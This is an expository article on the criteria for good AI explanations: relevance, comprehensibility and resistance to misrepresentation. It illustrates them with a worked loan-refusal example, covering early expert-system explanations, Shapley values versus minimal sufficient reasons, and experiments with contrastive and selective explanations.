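# What makes an AI explanation good: relevance, comprehensibility and resistance to misrepresentation

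## What an explanation of an AI system is, and what has been asked of it

An explanation of an AI system's output is information that a person receives in answer to a question about why or how the system produced that output. People want such explanations when a bank turns down a loan, when a program recommends a treatment to a doctor, or when a court consults a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The research field that tries to supply them is called explainable AI, or XAI. The person who receives an explanation is its reader, even if it comes as a chart or a highlighted image. The person or organisation that chooses and delivers it is the provider.

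An explanation of an AI system can fail by answering a question the reader did not have, being too hard to follow, or leaving the reader with a false picture of the system. Three criteria correspond to these failures. Relevance is the degree to which an explanation answers the reader's question in a way that serves their purpose. Comprehensibility is the degree to which the intended reader can, with reasonable effort, understand the explanation and draw correct conclusions from it. Resistance to misrepresentation requires that an explanation both describe the model accurately and be unlikely to give readers false beliefs. Researchers have drawn up longer lists of criteria since the first medical advice programs, but most of the entries are versions of these three.

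### Models, features and outputs

A model is the part of an AI system that turns inputs into an output. Each item of input, such as an applicant's income or one pixel of an image, is an input feature. The output may be a label, a score, a paragraph of text or a decision on a loan. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) note that a working system may combine several models and add business rules and blacklists, so the reason for a decision can lie outside any one model.

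A local explanation covers one output (why did the model refuse this applicant?), while a global explanation covers the model as a whole (how does it treat applicants in general?). *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that a global explanation sometimes yields local ones, because one can apply it to a single person's data. Deriving a global explanation from a local one is harder, because a reader may learn very little from the reason for one refusal about how the model would treat somebody else.

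Local and global explanations both describe the model rather than the world. Martens and colleagues separate the question "why did the system deny me credit?" from "why am I not credit-worthy?" A model may use a feature merely because it predicts repayment well, in which case an accurate explanation of the refusal does not show the applicant what causes people to default.

### Ana's refused loan

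An invented case is small enough to check by hand. A lender's model receives four features: monthly income, debt, job tenure (years in the present job) and postcode. It approves an application when

income ≥ 3,000 euros AND (debt ≤ 10,000 euros OR job tenure ≥ 5 years)

and refuses every other application. The model receives the postcode but never uses it. Ana earns 2,800 euros a month, owes 12,000 euros and has held her job for two years, and the model refuses her. She falls short on all three tests. If her income rose to 3,000 euros the model would still refuse her, because she would also have to bring her debt down to 10,000 euros or reach five years in her job.

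The lender could explain this refusal in several forms. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. One common method, SHAP, uses arithmetic from cooperative game theory. Phillips and colleagues describe the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. For Ana, the calculation needs a reference applicant whom the model approves, say one with an income of 4,000 euros, a debt of 5,000 and eight years in the job. It starts from that applicant, swaps in Ana's values one at a time, and records which swap turns the approval into a refusal. Income, debt and tenure can be swapped in six orders. The income swap brings the refusal in four of them, the debt swap in one, and the tenure swap in one. The postcode swap never does, wherever it falls in the order. Counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0, the attribution is −4/6 for income, −1/6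 for debt, −1/6 for tenure and 0 for postcode. These numbers add up to −1, the change in output from approval to refusal.

A rationale marks the parts of the input that mattered, without giving numbers. On Ana's application form, it could highlight income, debt and tenure but not the postcode.

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. Ana might be told, "With an income of 3,000 euros and a debt of 10,000 euros, you would have got the loan." She would also have got it with an income of 3,000 euros and five years in the job. Phillips and colleagues observe that one decision often has several very different counterfactuals, and that methods usually present only one, which is meant to be close to the person's actual situation. Which of Ana's two counterfactuals is closer depends on how one weighs 2,000 euros of debt against three more years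 in the job.

The lender could also give Ana a rule. The full rule would be a global explanation. A partial rule, such as "the model refuses everyone who earns less than 3,000 euros", covers her case and is true of every other applicant as well. Most models in use are far too complicated to write out as rules, so researchers fit a simpler model that imitates the original, either near one input or everywhere, and present that instead. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) classes such imitations as function-based explanations, alongside feature attributions and explanations by example. An example for Ana might be an earlier applicant who earned 2,750 euros a month and whom the model also refused.

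An explanation can also be a plain sentence, such as "Your income was too low for this loan." A clerk may have written it, or a programmer may have stored it in advance. A language model can also produce such sentences about its own answers, and these are called self-explanations.

All of these describe one refusal by one model. Martens and colleagues accept that a single decision can have several reasonable explanations, but warn that this variety can make the explanations seem inconsistent and unreliable to the people who receive them.

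### What users made of the first explanations

People wanted explanations of AI systems before there were models whose reasoning they couldn't read. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford developed MYCIN to advise physicians on treating infections. It was an expert system, a program that reasons with if-then rules drawn from specialists. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, recall that MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the team realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Randall Davis later turned the command into WHY and added HOW, so that a user could move up or down the chain of reasoning.

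*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which a program displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists three facts already established and gives the rule that if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (weight 0.8) that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. Typing WHY again brings up the next rule in the chain. The explanation is a printout of the reasoning trace, the record of the rules the program applied.

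Buchanan and Shortliffe report a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable advice program. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, gives four reasons why the traces did not meet this requirement. The printouts mirrored the structure of the rule base, which users often found hard to follow. They were wordy, repeated themselves and included internal arithmetic. They gave minute detail to users who wanted an overview, and they took no account of what a user already knew. Gilbert concludes that a trace helps the engineer who is debugging the rules but has limited value for the typical user, who would need to know the rules already to understand it.

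A trace, which software translated directly from a program's code, was accurate but confused physicians. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) prints one from a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis, showing how it allowed for a patient's thyroid disease. Three of the four operations listed after the disease is noted are bookkeeping. The other sets a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, but readers are never told outright that the program is about to lower the dose. Programmers could instead write readable explanations in advance, as "canned text", but they could later change the code and forget to update the text, so nobody could guarantee that the description matched what the program did.

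A clear trace of a program's reasoning could still fail to answer the user's question. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes how Clancey repeatedly ran into this problem when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule is that children under eight should not get the antibiotic tetracycline. MYCIN could print the rule but had no record of the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN always interpreted WHY as asking what a piece of information was for, so a student who wanted to know why the rule was right got no answer. In *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, Wallis and Shortliffe similarly admit that MYCIN's answers accurately described part of its reasoning but that the program did not fit them to the questioner's aims or knowledge.

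Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) sum up the lesson of those years in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA. A summary of the program's inner workings might be true but not what the user wanted to know, or not something the user could understand. This lesson covers two of the three criteria, relevance and comprehensibility. The evidence for it comes mainly from the experience of people who built these systems. Swartout's trials with medical students and fellows were informal, and the survey records what physicians asked for, which may differ from what would have helped them. Still, the builders were criticising their own work, and their complaints agree.

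Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues describe two kinds of repair that developers tried in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*. Some developers gave the system explicit knowledge of its own strategy and generated both the rules and the explanations from it. Others left the system unchanged and used separate software to construct a chain of reasons from the data to the conclusion after the system had reached it. Much of current XAI resembles the second repair, since many methods, as Martens and colleagues note, use one algorithm to explain another's output after the fact. Unlike a trace, such an explanation is not guaranteed to be accurate.

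### Three lists of requirements

In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) set out nine requirements, based on studies of how people explain things and on their own work building explanation software. Fidelity means that an explanation accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning. For Moore and Paris, this rules out canned text, because the system must generate its explanations from the same knowledge it uses to solve the problem. Naturalness means that explanations follow the patterns of human discourse and are coherent, both within one answer and across a whole dialogue. Sensitivity means that the system adapts its explanations to the user's knowledge and goals, the situation and the earlier conversation. Responsiveness is the ability to handle follow-up questions, and flexibility is having more than one way to answer. The system must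 also be able to draw on several sources of knowledge, since users ask many kinds of question. The other three requirements (extensibility, portability and the ability to learn new strategies) concern the engineering of the software.

In their own example of sensitivity, a program that advised programmers recommended replacing one command with another. The two commands differed in many ways, but the program mentioned only the difference relevant to the user's goal of writing code that is easy to maintain. It also defined one technical term that, according to its record of the user, would be new to them. Selecting the difference made the explanation more relevant, and adding the definition made it more comprehensible, so sensitivity covers parts of both criteria.

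A second list comes from the philosopher of language Paul Grice, who proposed in 1975 that people in conversation expect one another to observe four maxims. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, brought the maxims into the field, following the psychologist Denis Hilton, who argued that explanations are conversations and follow the same rules. In their rough gloss, quality means saying only what you believe, quantity means saying only as much as is necessary, relation means saying only what is relevant, and manner means saying it in a nice way. (For Grice, manner was mostly about clarity, and quantity also meant not saying too little.) They want the maxims to apply to charts and images as well as words. More broadly, they complained that AI researchers were designing explanations for people like themselves. In a quick scan of 17 papers on the subject, they found few that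 drew on research into how humans explain.

Unlike the items on an engineer's checklist, the maxims are rules that listeners expect speakers to follow, so listeners draw conclusions from what a speaker includes or leaves out. Mueller and colleagues mention, for example, that explaining something a person already understands may suggest to them that they have not understood it.

Phillips and colleagues propose four principles. The first, explanation, requires the system to give evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, but sets no standard for their quality. The second, meaningful, requires that the intended recipients can understand the explanation, and also covers relevance to the question at hand. The third, explanation accuracy, requires that the explanation correctly reflect how the system produced its output. They distinguish this from decision accuracy. If Ana would have repaid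 the loan, the refusal was a mistake, but a correct statement of the rule behind it is still an accurate explanation. The fourth, knowledge limits, requires that the system operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. In their example, a bird species classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird.

### How the lists compare

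The table sorts these lists and two more recent ones by criterion. Subhash and colleagues surveyed the mathematical definitions in the machine-learning literature and found that almost all fall into four families. Martens and colleagues list seven faults, so their entries are things a provider should avoid.

| List | Relevance | Comprehensibility | Faithfulness to the model | Not misleading | Outside the three criteria |
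|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Paris | sensitivity to goals; several knowledge sources; responsiveness | naturalness; sensitivity to knowledge; flexibility | fidelity | no separate entry | extensibility; portability; adaptive capabilities |
| Grice's maxims, in Miller and colleagues | relation | manner; quantity (not too much) | quality, roughly | quantity (not too little) | none |
| Phillips and colleagues | part of "meaningful" | meaningful | explanation accuracy | no separate entry | explanation (that there is one); knowledge limits |
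| Subhash and colleagues | none | complexity | faithfulness | no separate entry | robustness; homogeneity |
| Martens and colleagues | irrelevant; unnecessary | incoherent | unfaithful | cherry-picked | unstable; revealing |

Some of the placements are debatable. Grice's maxim of quality concerns a speaker's sincerity, and software has no beliefs to be sincere about, so faithfulness is only the nearest counterpart to it in software. Subhash and colleagues have a gap under relevance because they deal only with properties that can be expressed as a formula over a model and an explanation, and such a formula doesn't include the reader's question.

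The last column lists properties that matter but aren't part of what makes an explanation good for its reader. Stability, which Subhash and colleagues call robustness, concerns how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. They value it because readers assume that an explanation for one case carries over to similar cases. In a starker example from Martens and colleagues, an approximate version of SHAP, run twice on the same credit decision with different random seeds, produces two different sets of important features, which strongly suggests that something is wrong with the explanations. But stability has no value by itself. "We considered all your data" is a stable explanation because it stays the same for every input, but it doesn't help Ana. And when a model's behaviour changes abruptly, as this one's does at 3,000 euros, an accurate explanation has to change with it.

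Privacy usually protects someone other than the reader. A counterfactual that names 3,000 euros reveals the lender's threshold, and Martens and colleagues use almost the same sentence as their example of an explanation that reveals too much. Phillips and colleagues add that one explanation may reveal little, but many combined could reveal how the system works. Knowledge limits concern whether the model should have produced an output at all. Suppose the lender built its model for people on monthly salaries and Ana earns her money in two summer months. A perfect account of the refusal would then explain an output that the lender should not have used. Homogeneity means that explanations are equally good across groups of people, a condition one can place on any of the three criteria.

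### Why the third criterion has two parts

The "not misleading" column is the emptiest in the table, and an explanation can be accurate without meeting that requirement. Suppose the lender truthfully writes to Ana, "Your income is below the 3,000 euros we require." Following the maxim of quantity, Ana reasonably assumes that the lender has told her what she needs to know, so she takes its silence about her debt as a sign that her debt is in order. She concludes that another 200 euros a month would get her the loan and negotiates a raise, but the model refuses her again because of her debt and short tenure.

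Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes the model's behaviour. Metrics can assess it by comparing the explanation with the model, without involving a reader. Whether an explanation misleads, however, depends on who reads it. The lender's analyst, who knows the full rule, could read the letter to Ana without forming a false belief. An explanation can also be unfaithful without misleading a particular reader. A printout that wrongly gives Ana's postcode as the reason for the decision would not mislead the analyst.

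Phillips and colleagues quote a definition of faithfulness, by the researcher Adrian Weller, that combines the two properties by also requiring that an explanation not hide important details. Keeping them separate is useful in practice because they need different tests. Martens and colleagues list "unfaithful" and "cherry-picked" as separate faults. In their example of cherry-picking, a bank shows a woman a true counterfactual about income, job tenure and loan amount, but deliberately withholds another true one, that the model would have approved her had she been a man. Testing the first counterfactual against the model would find no error. To detect the fault, someone has to ask what the applicant now believes about the bank's system and whether that belief is true.

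## Relevance to the reader's question

Under Grice's maxim of relation, speakers should say only what is relevant. A fact about a refused loan can be relevant to the outcome, because it affected what the model did, to the question the reader asked, or to the reader's purpose in asking it. A fact can be relevant in one of these ways but not in another. Ana's debt affected the decision to refuse her loan, but it doesn't answer every sensible question about the refusal. Her postcode could be what she most needs to hear about, even though it had no effect on the decision.

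### Facts that made no difference

Philosophers of science encountered irrelevant explanations decades before researchers in explainable AI did. Carl Hempel held that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises, including at least one law that the deduction needs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the idea behind this model is that the deduction gives understanding by showing that the event was to be expected.

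Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, attacked the model with the case of John Jones, who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, so it follows that Jones avoided becoming pregnant. The premises are true and the deduction is valid, but men do not become pregnant whether or not they take the pills. Salmon argued that the explanation fails because the event is exactly as probable without the cited fact as with it. As a first approximation, an explanation should cite facts that change the probability of what happened.

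A lender could make the same mistake in a letter to Ana: "Our model refuses every applicant from postcode 1070 who earns less than 3,000 euros. You live in 1070 and earn 2,800 euros." Both sentences are true and the refusal follows from them. The postcode is as irrelevant as the pills were, but Ana could easily conclude that she should have applied from another address.

Comparing refusal rates is not enough to show whether a model uses an applicant's postcode. If the model uses income, and people in 1070 earn less than average, it refuses a larger share of applicants from 1070 even though it never uses the postcode. A better test is to change the postcode in an application and run the model again.

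### Minimal sufficient reasons

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, use a definition of relevance that rests on this possibility. Write v for the applicant's actual feature values and κ(v) for the model's output. A set X of features is sufficient for the output if every possible input that agrees with v on the features in X gets the same output:

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

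A sufficient set of features is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant to the output if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise.

Ana's refusal has two minimal sufficient reasons. One is {income}, since the model refuses anyone who earns 2,800 euros. The other is {debt, tenure}, since the model refuses anyone who owes 12,000 euros and has been in the job for two years, however much they earn. Income, debt and tenure are therefore relevant, and the postcode is irrelevant. The set {income, postcode} also guarantees a refusal, as does the set of all four features, so without the minimality requirement every feature would count as relevant to every decision.

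One can also look for the smallest sets of features that would have to change for the output to change. For Ana these are {income, debt} and {income, tenure}, her two counterfactuals from the first section. Each must contain at least one feature from every minimal sufficient reason, because otherwise one of the reasons for refusing her would still stand. Marques-Silva and Huang use a general form of this result to show that both methods always identify the same relevant features.

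### The dispute over Shapley values

In this sense, a feature is either relevant or not, but people who explain models usually want to know which features mattered most. The standard tool for this is the Shapley value, the quantity from game theory that SHAP approximates. The first section computed it for Ana by comparing her with one approved applicant, but a more common version compares her with an average over all possible applicants.

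Suppose each feature either passes or fails its test, with equal probability. Income, debt and tenure then have eight combinations, and the model approves the three that combine sufficient income with low debt, long tenure or both. Before any of Ana's values are known, her chance of approval is 3/8. The calculation adds her values one at a time and measures how much each one changes that chance.

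| Values revealed | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
| debt only | 1/4 |
| tenure only | 1/4 |
| debt and tenure | 0 |
| income, alone or with any others | 0 |

The three values can be revealed in six orders. Income lowers the chance by 3/8 in the two orders where it comes first, by 1/4 in the two where it comes second, and by nothing in the two where it comes last, because the chance is already 0. Its average change is −5/24. Debt lowers the chance by 1/8 in the two orders where it comes first, by 1/4 in the one where it comes second after tenure, and by nothing in the other three, for an average change of −2/24. Tenure gets −2/24 by the same arithmetic, and the postcode gets 0. The scores add up to −9/24, the fall from 3/8 to 0. They differ from the earlier −4/6, −1/6 and −1/6 only because the comparison is different.

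For Ana, the postcode is irrelevant under both Shapley values and minimal sufficient reasons. The two methods differ on whether debt matters for her colleague Ben, who earns 3,200 euros, owes 12,000 and has six years in the job. The model approves him. His income and tenure guarantee approval whatever he owes, and they form his only minimal sufficient reason, so his debt is irrelevant by that method. But his Shapley values are +10/24 for income, +7/24 for tenure and −2/24 for debt.

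Marques-Silva and Huang found a case in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score. Their classifier has four features, each either 0 or 1. Its output is 1 only if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1. When all four features are 0, the output is 0, and features 2, 3 and 4 together guarantee that output, so feature 1 is irrelevant. But feature 1 scores 0.172, while the three relevant features score −0.120 each. This happens because of the averaging. With nothing revealed, the chance that the output is 1 is 3/16. Revealing that feature 1 is 0 doubles that chance to 3/8, although revealing the other features then reduces it to 0.

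To see how common such cases are, they checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 99.67 per cent of the functions, some irrelevant feature got a non-zero score. In 61.72 per cent, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one, and in 1.90 per cent, an irrelevant feature outranked every other. A function counts towards these figures if even one of its sixteen inputs shows the problem. When each input is counted separately, the rates in their data are roughly 75, 10 and 0.16 per cent. Most of these functions are nothing like a model a lender would build, so neither set of figures indicates how often the problem arises in practice. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that functions with such faults exist for any number of features.

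Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that using Shapley values to explain models is "fundamentally flawed". They consider the objection that a careful reader would not mistake the irrelevant feature in their example for a reason for the output, because its score is positive while the relevant features' scores are negative. They answer that the irrelevant feature plays no part in changing the output either. They also found that in 11.65 per cent of functions an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one whose score has the same sign.

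A more serious worry is that the whole result depends on Marques-Silva and Huang's definition of relevance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that the definition mirrors one that logicians have studied since the 1990s, and that counting only the sufficient sets with the fewest features would not fix the problem with Shapley values. This answers the charge that the definition is arbitrary, but the two methods may still answer different questions. The first is whether Ben's debt mattered, given his income and tenure, and it did not. The second is whether high debt tends to count against applicants to this lender. It does, and −2/24 correctly measures how much. The problem arises when a provider shows Ben the second answer under a heading like "factors in your decision", which most people would read as an answer to the first question. Marques-Silva and Huang can also cite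 early advocates of Shapley values, who promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a score of 0.

Even a feature that the model never uses can get a non-zero score, depending on how the method fills in values it has not yet revealed. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) illustrates this with a function that returns its first input. The unused second input always scores zero if the method treats the inputs as independent, but it can get a non-zero score if the method accounts for correlations, because it carries information about the first. With such a method, Ana's postcode would get a negative score if low earners cluster there, which is the same difficulty that arises when comparing frequencies.

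Some later work tries to repair the scores rather than discard them. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the faults entirely to the function that assigns a value to each set of revealed features, which in SHAP is an average output. One alternative is to give a set the value 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. Ana's income then scores 4/6 and her debt and tenure 1/6 each. Ben's income and tenure score 1/2 each, and his debt scores 0. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) makes explicit the underlying requirement that a feature should score 0 if and only if it is irrelevant. These scores can be very hard to compute for a large model, because doing so requires establishing which sets of features guarantee the output.

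### Why this and not that?

"Your income was too low" is a minimal sufficient reason for refusing Ana. But it may not answer her question, because "why did you refuse me?" can mean more than one thing.

van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, analysed a why-question into three parts. The topic is the fact that the questioner wants explained. The contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic, and the questioner wants to know why the topic came true rather than the others. The relevance relation determines what sort of consideration counts as an answer, such as a cause, a purpose or a rule. The alternatives that did not come true are the foils. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* applies this to the question why Adam ate the apple: "because he was hungry" may satisfy one version of the question and completely miss another, depending on the foil.

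Ana's refusal can have several foils. If she means "why did you refuse me and not Ben?", the answer is that Ben earns enough and has been in his job longer. Her debt is not part of the answer because she and Ben owe the same amount, even though it is relevant to her refusal in the sense of the previous sections. If she means "why did you refuse me instead of lending me less?", none of her features answers the question, because the lender set up the model so that it can only approve or refuse.

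The relevance relation can vary even when the topic and the contrast class stay the same. Van Fraassen illustrates this with a story about a guest who asks why a tower has to cast such a long shadow over the terrace. Normally the height of a tower explains the length of its shadow. In the story, though, the builder chose the height so that the shadow would reach the terrace, and in that context the shadow explains the height. MYCIN always interpreted WHY in the same way, so it had a single relevance relation built in.

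Kitcher and Salmon objected that if context alone decides what counts as relevant, anything could count. A believer in astrology could ask why the bank refused her, with astrological influence as the relevance relation, and an accurate account of the planets' positions would be an explanation. They argued that van Fraassen could avoid this only by accepting that theories have some objective explanatory virtue beyond fitting the observations, which he would not want to do. Relevance is easier to restrict for AI models, because the model determines which facts made a difference to its decision. An answer to Ana's question about the decision has to give facts that made a difference and that address her foil.

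Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought contrastive questions to the attention of AI researchers. He surveyed over 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and reported four main findings. The first is that people ask why P happened instead of some Q, rather than just why P happened. They often leave Q, the foil, unstated. Another is that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and pick one or two causes from what may be an enormous number.

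Miller's running example is an imaginary program that identifies arthropods in photographs. When a user asks why an image shows a spider instead of a beetle, the program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. A full list of the spider's features would also include the lack of a stinger, but beetles don't have stingers either, so that feature would only help someone who had expected a bee. Later the user asks why the program didn't choose an octopus, which also has eight legs, and the program replies that it only classifies arthropods. As with Ana's smaller loan, the foil is not an output the model can give.

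Foils make it easy to confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones. A contrastive explanation gives the difference between two outcomes (why this treatment and not that one?), while a counterfactual explanation gives a change to the input. The distinction is less clear when a model has only two outputs, as Ana's does, but with seven options the choice of foil matters a good deal.

### Testing explanations aimed at a likely error

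Miller's evidence comes from how people explain things to one another. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI's explanations help more when they address the answer a person was likely to give. Participants read short descriptions of fictional people and chose the best of seven exercises for each. One was Natalie, a 62-year-old retiree who wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and who likes indoor group activities. The AI recommended pilates.

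A one-sided explanation listed all the points in favour of pilates: its intensity, its benefits for muscle and flexibility, and its indoor group setting. The contrastive explanation first mentioned that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie and that it may build more muscle. It then gave the one advantage of pilates, which was flexibility. The researchers chose resistance training as the foil by fitting a second model to the choices people made without help, and using it to predict the most likely wrong answer.

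The analysis covered 628 online participants in five groups. Everyone did five tasks alone, then fourteen tasks with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The scores below are the shares of correct answers in the last five tasks, adjusted for performance in the first five.

| Help during the fourteen tasks | Score afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| Contrast with the predicted wrong answer | 0.47 |
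| Contrast with the participant's own answer, given first | 0.43 |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 0.41 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.39 |
| No AI | 0.32 |

People who saw the predicted foil learned significantly more than people who saw one-sided explanations (p = 0.02, effect size 0.35 standard deviations). This is decent evidence that contrastive explanations help people learn. The evidence that choosing the right foil matters is weaker. The difference between predicted and random foils was only marginally significant (p = 0.09), which Buçinca and colleagues attribute partly to the random exercises also being fairly sensible choices. Participants whose foil was their own answer, which should have been the perfect foil, did not learn significantly more than the one-sided group. Perhaps having an AI criticise people's answers interferes with their learning, since these participants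 also felt less competent and less free in their choices.

Better-aimed explanations also did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. The researchers made the AI wrong in about 29 per cent of the tasks, and participants followed its wrong advice 58 per cent of the time with both one-sided explanations and those using predicted foils. In those tasks, however, the foil was an even worse exercise than the AI's suggestion, so the contrast supported the wrong answer. The experiment used one type of task and paid online participants, and tested them immediately after the training. The explanations were mostly about exercise, so people learned how to choose a workout, not how the AI worked.

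### Showing only what readers judge relevant

Another way to fit an explanation to its reader is to ask readers what they consider relevant and play down the rest. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried this with film reviews. A model judged whether each review was positive or negative, and LIME, an attribution method, highlighted the ten words that contributed most to its judgement. The researchers trained the model on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it was right 85.2 per cent of the time.

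The first experiment divided 118 participants into three groups. One group saw the ordinary highlights. Another first read ten reviews and wrote down the words they considered important for judging them. The third group read the same ten reviews with the AI's highlights and marked which of the highlighted words they agreed with. A small statistical model for each participant used these answers to predict which words that person would find relevant in new reviews, and the display greyed out the other highlighted words. Everyone then judged twenty new reviews, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. A second experiment, with 161 participants, used answers from a panel of similar people instead of each participant's own.

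Lai and colleagues found evidence that the selected highlights improved people's decisions and made them less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. Participants also felt they understood the model better. But some of the benefit, such as finding the AI more useful, came from being asked for input rather than from the selection itself, and giving that input added to their workload. The first experiment also used the same twenty reviews for everyone, so its results may depend to some extent on those reviews.

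These experiments select words for their relevance to the task, which can differ from their relevance to the model's output. If the model called a review positive because of the word "Tuesday", a sensible participant would not list "Tuesday" as important, and the display would grey it out. That removes a distraction for someone judging the film, but it plays down the best evidence for someone who wants to know whether the model is any good. This is partly why Lai and colleagues greyed the words out instead of deleting them.

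### What the reader wants the explanation for

Martens and colleagues list five purposes for explanations: getting people to adopt a system, justifying individual decisions, exposing faulty reasoning so that someone can correct it, improving the model, and helping people learn over the long term. Lai and colleagues match purposes like these with different ways of selecting what to show. An engineer looking for faults needs to see the features the model should not be using. An auditor who suspects bias needs to see features such as race and gender, and any that correlate with them. A rejected loan applicant who wants to try again needs to see the features she can change.

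Ana might have any of several purposes. If she wants to apply again, she needs her two counterfactuals and some idea of which is easier to reach, probably the one about debt. Lai and colleagues give a large rise in income as an example of something applicants cannot easily change, but every route to Ana's approval requires a higher income. If the letter mentioned only her debt because it is easier to change, she might work on reducing it without knowing that this would not be enough by itself.

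If she wants to contest the refusal because she thinks the lender has her details wrong, she needs to see the values it used and know which errors would matter. Showing that she owes only 9,000 euros would not overturn the decision, because her income alone guarantees a refusal. She would also have to show that the lender had her income wrong.

If Ana suspects that the lender turned her down because of where she lives, she needs a statement that the model ignores her postcode. Marques-Silva and Huang argue that there is no reason to include irrelevant features in an explanation, and the postcode is irrelevant by the definition of minimal sufficient reasons. Their argument holds for the question "why did the model refuse me?" but not as a general rule, because a reader can have a good reason to ask about a feature that turns out to have made no difference. The letter about postcode 1070 was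 objectionable because it presented the postcode as a reason. A letter that told Ana the postcode played no part would be accurate and useful.

### Questions that readers do not know to ask

So far, this section has taken the reader's question and purpose as given, but readers may not know what to ask. Suppose Ana assumes that lenders only look at income. She asks if her income was the problem, and the truthful answer is yes. She doesn't ask about her debt or tenure because she doesn't know they count. An explanation that scored perfectly for relevance to her question would still leave her, as in the first section, negotiating a raise that won't get her the loan. Asking readers what they consider relevant has the same problem, and Lai and colleagues concede that people sometimes lack the knowledge to say. They suggest asking experts in the field instead, but warn that the choice of whom to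 ask can also introduce biases.

The usual reply is that the provider should anticipate the questions. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) bases a theory of explanation on this idea. In this theory, an AI system keeps its own model of the task and a model of what the person believes about the system. An explanation is information that brings the person's model closer to the system's. In Ana's case, the lender would guess that she believes "income of 3,000 euros or more means approval", compare that with the actual rule, and tell her about the missing condition on debt and tenure, even if she did not know to ask about it.

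The predicted foils in the exercise experiment were a simple version of the same approach, and they give a first indication that anticipating an error can work without asking the reader anything. The predictions were rough, because Buçinca and colleagues used a single model of the average person, although the people whose choices they had collected disagreed widely about the best exercise. They expect that personal models would do better. Anticipating errors is in some ways easier for a lender, which can learn from complaints and repeat applications what refused applicants tend to misunderstand, and which has far fewer possible misunderstandings to deal with than a doctor does.

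A guess about the reader can be wrong, and a provider that models its readers' beliefs well enough to correct them could also exploit those beliefs. Sreedharan and colleagues devote a chapter to how the same techniques can be used to obscure and deceive. An honest lender might prefer to guess less and tell Ana the actual rule, the values it used, both counterfactuals and the features it ignored. That would answer nearly every question in this section, provided that Ana could pick out the answer to her own question and understand it.

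## Comprehensibility for the intended reader

A letter stating the lender's full rule would give Ana all the information she needs, but she could still misread it. Suppose it says, "You need an income of 3,000 euros and a debt of at most 10,000 euros or five years in your job." Ana could take this to mean that five years in her job would be enough on its own. If she then waited three years and applied again on the same income, the model would reject her application. The lender's analyst would read the same sentence correctly because he or she knows that the income condition always applies.

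The reader's task matters too. Ana can see from her Shapley values (−5/24 for income, −2/24 each for debt and tenure) that her income counted most, but she could not use them to work out what would get her a loan. Pinto and Paquette (2024) note in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that an explanation that suits a researcher who is carefully modifying a model may be useless to a teacher who needs to know, during a lesson, why a student is struggling. Calling an explanation "comprehensible" therefore means little without naming the reader and the task. The definition also mentions reasonable effort, because many readers could work out a difficult explanation given enough time.

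In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) showed three specialists an interface that sets a model's rules beside its feature attributions. The specialist with no background in XAI found it harder than the other two did to connect the rules to the attributions. One person is very little evidence, but most people who receive explanations of AI decisions have no background in XAI either.

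### Short, plausible, satisfying or simple

A short explanation can still be hard for its reader to understand. Suppose the lender's staff call the income test "gate one", and Ana's letter reads "Failed gate one." The analyst would know exactly what happened, but Ana would not. A letter that gave the threshold and her own income would be easier for her to understand, even if it were ten times as long.

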